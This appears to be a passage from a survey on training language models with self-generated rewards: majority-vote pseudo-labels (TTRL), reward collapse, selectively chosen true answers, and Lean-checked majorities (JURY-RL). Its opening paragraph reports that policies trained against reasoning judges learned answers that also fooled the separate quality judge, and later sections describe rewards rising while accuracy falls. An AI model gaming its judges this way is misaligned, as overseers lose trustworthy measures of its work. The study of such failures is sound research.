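A panel could block a trick that fools only one of its members. But in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge meant to measure their true quality. They also report that the survey's methods for combining judges had not been tested in reinforcement learning, so there is little direct evidence of how well a panel resists gaming.

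### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can also replace the judge with a vote among the policy's own answers. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the policy answers each question 64 times. The most common answer serves as the answer key, so answers that match it earn 1 and all others earn 0. Researchers call this majority voting, although the winning answer often gets far fewer than half the votes.

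Zuo and colleagues trained models on a benchmark's questions without the true answers, then tested them on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average across four benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 26.8% to 35.0% on average. The same Qwen model also improved with random rewards, so some of its gains may not depend on the majority votes being right.

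At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. When wrong answers are widely scattered, they rarely match a wrong majority, so most of them still correctly earn 0. Before training, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses. Suppose eight attempts at 17 × 24 give 398 twice, the right answer 408 once, and five other wrong numbers once each. The vote picks 398, so three rewards are wrong, because the two attempts that answered 398 earn 1 and the one that answered 408 earns 0. The other five attempts correctly earn 0, so five of the eight rewards are right.

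If the winning answer is wrong and has a share *m* of the attempts, the right answer's share is at most *m*, so at most 2*m* of the rewards are wrong. With *m* at 16.6%, at least two-thirds of the rewards are right even though the vote is wrong.

But reward accuracy can be misleading. In the example with 398, five of the eight rewards are right, but GRPO gives an advantage of +1.73 to the two attempts that answered 398 and −0.58 to every other attempt, including the right one. Training on that problem pushes the model towards 398. Youden's index, *J*, is −0.29 for this group, because the one right answer failed and two of the seven wrong ones passed. The vote gives a useful signal about correctness only when the right answer wins.

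Taking more samples can make a majority vote less accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favor a different answer. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote 27% of the time with nine samples but only about 2% of the time with 101. If the percentages are reversed, the wrong answer wins 73% of the time with nine samples and about 98% of the time with 101.

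### When the majority gets worse

Under majority voting, each attempt earns a reward for matching the majority answer, right or wrong. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority rewards worked at least as well as rewards based on the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while its accuracy and the model's test scores fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the study's majority-vote runs, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

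He and colleagues explain the rise in reward with a simple model of training. If the majority answer has probability *p* and the KL penalty has strength β, the best policy for the current reward gives that answer a probability of

*pe*^(1/β) / (*pe*^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

If β is 1 and training reaches the best policy each time, for example, a probability of 30% rises to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

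If the majority answers never changed, a model whose majority answer was right on 60% of problems would end up with 60% accuracy and a perfect reward. In practice, the majority answers can get worse. Wang, Lu and colleagues found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) that these answers were already becoming less accurate before the model's performance dropped sharply. When they left out the problems with wrong majority answers, performance stayed stable, which is good evidence that those answers caused the drop.

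He and colleagues adjusted the training settings to delay the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. Runs that trained on only 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. This may explain why TTRL worked on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

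Majority rewards can improve a model even when the majority is almost always wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems where this was the case, and training on them still raised the model's scores on two other sets of problems. Some of the early gains from majority rewards therefore don't come from learning the right answers to the training problems. Making the model more consistent can help on any new problem where its most common answer is already right.

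### Adding a little outside verification

A few true answers can prevent the collapse if developers choose the right problems to label. For each group of sampled answers, Wang and colleagues compare the GRPO scores based on the majority answer with those based on the true answer. The distance between the two lists of scores indicates how much obtaining the true answer would change training.

In the example with 398, using the true answer would change the score of the right attempt from −0.58 to +2.65 and the scores of the two attempts that won the vote from +1.73 to −0.38. The distance between the two sets of scores, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is about 4.4. If none of the eight attempts had been right, using the true answer would have reduced every score to zero, a distance of about 2.8. If the majority had been right, the distance would have been zero.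 True answers are therefore most valuable on problems where the model sometimes finds the right answer but a wrong one gets more votes.

With true answers for 20% of the problems, choosing those problems by this distance gave the largest gains, while other ways of choosing, including at random, still led to collapse. Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the distance from signs such as the distribution of answers and the length of responses. The method using this classifier also dropped problems whose majority answer looked unreliable, unless it had obtained their true answers. It performed consistently better than TTRL and came much closer to the performance of training with every true answer.

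*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the majority answer with Lean. For each group of eight attempts, the system translates the problem and the majority answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. If the proof succeeds, the attempts that gave that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. If it fails, the majority answer gets a small penalty, and the remaining attempts get graded rewards that favour the more common answers among them. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability.

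| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority answer | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Model as judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Majority answer with Lean check | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

Training with the Lean check brought all three models to about the same level as training with true answers, even though translation errors made the check imperfect. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% for the model judge. The model judge accepted more of the correct answers (96.1% against 88.0%), but training with it produced lower average scores.

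The reward given after a failed check also mattered. When Chen and colleagues gave no reward in those cases, the averages were 33.48, 30.63 and 43.23, so the graded fallback accounts for part of the gain. When they rewarded the majority answer anyway, the averages fell to 28.26, 30.55 and 34.16, lower for every model than with majority voting and no check. They attribute this to training that reinforced a false consensus after verification had failed.
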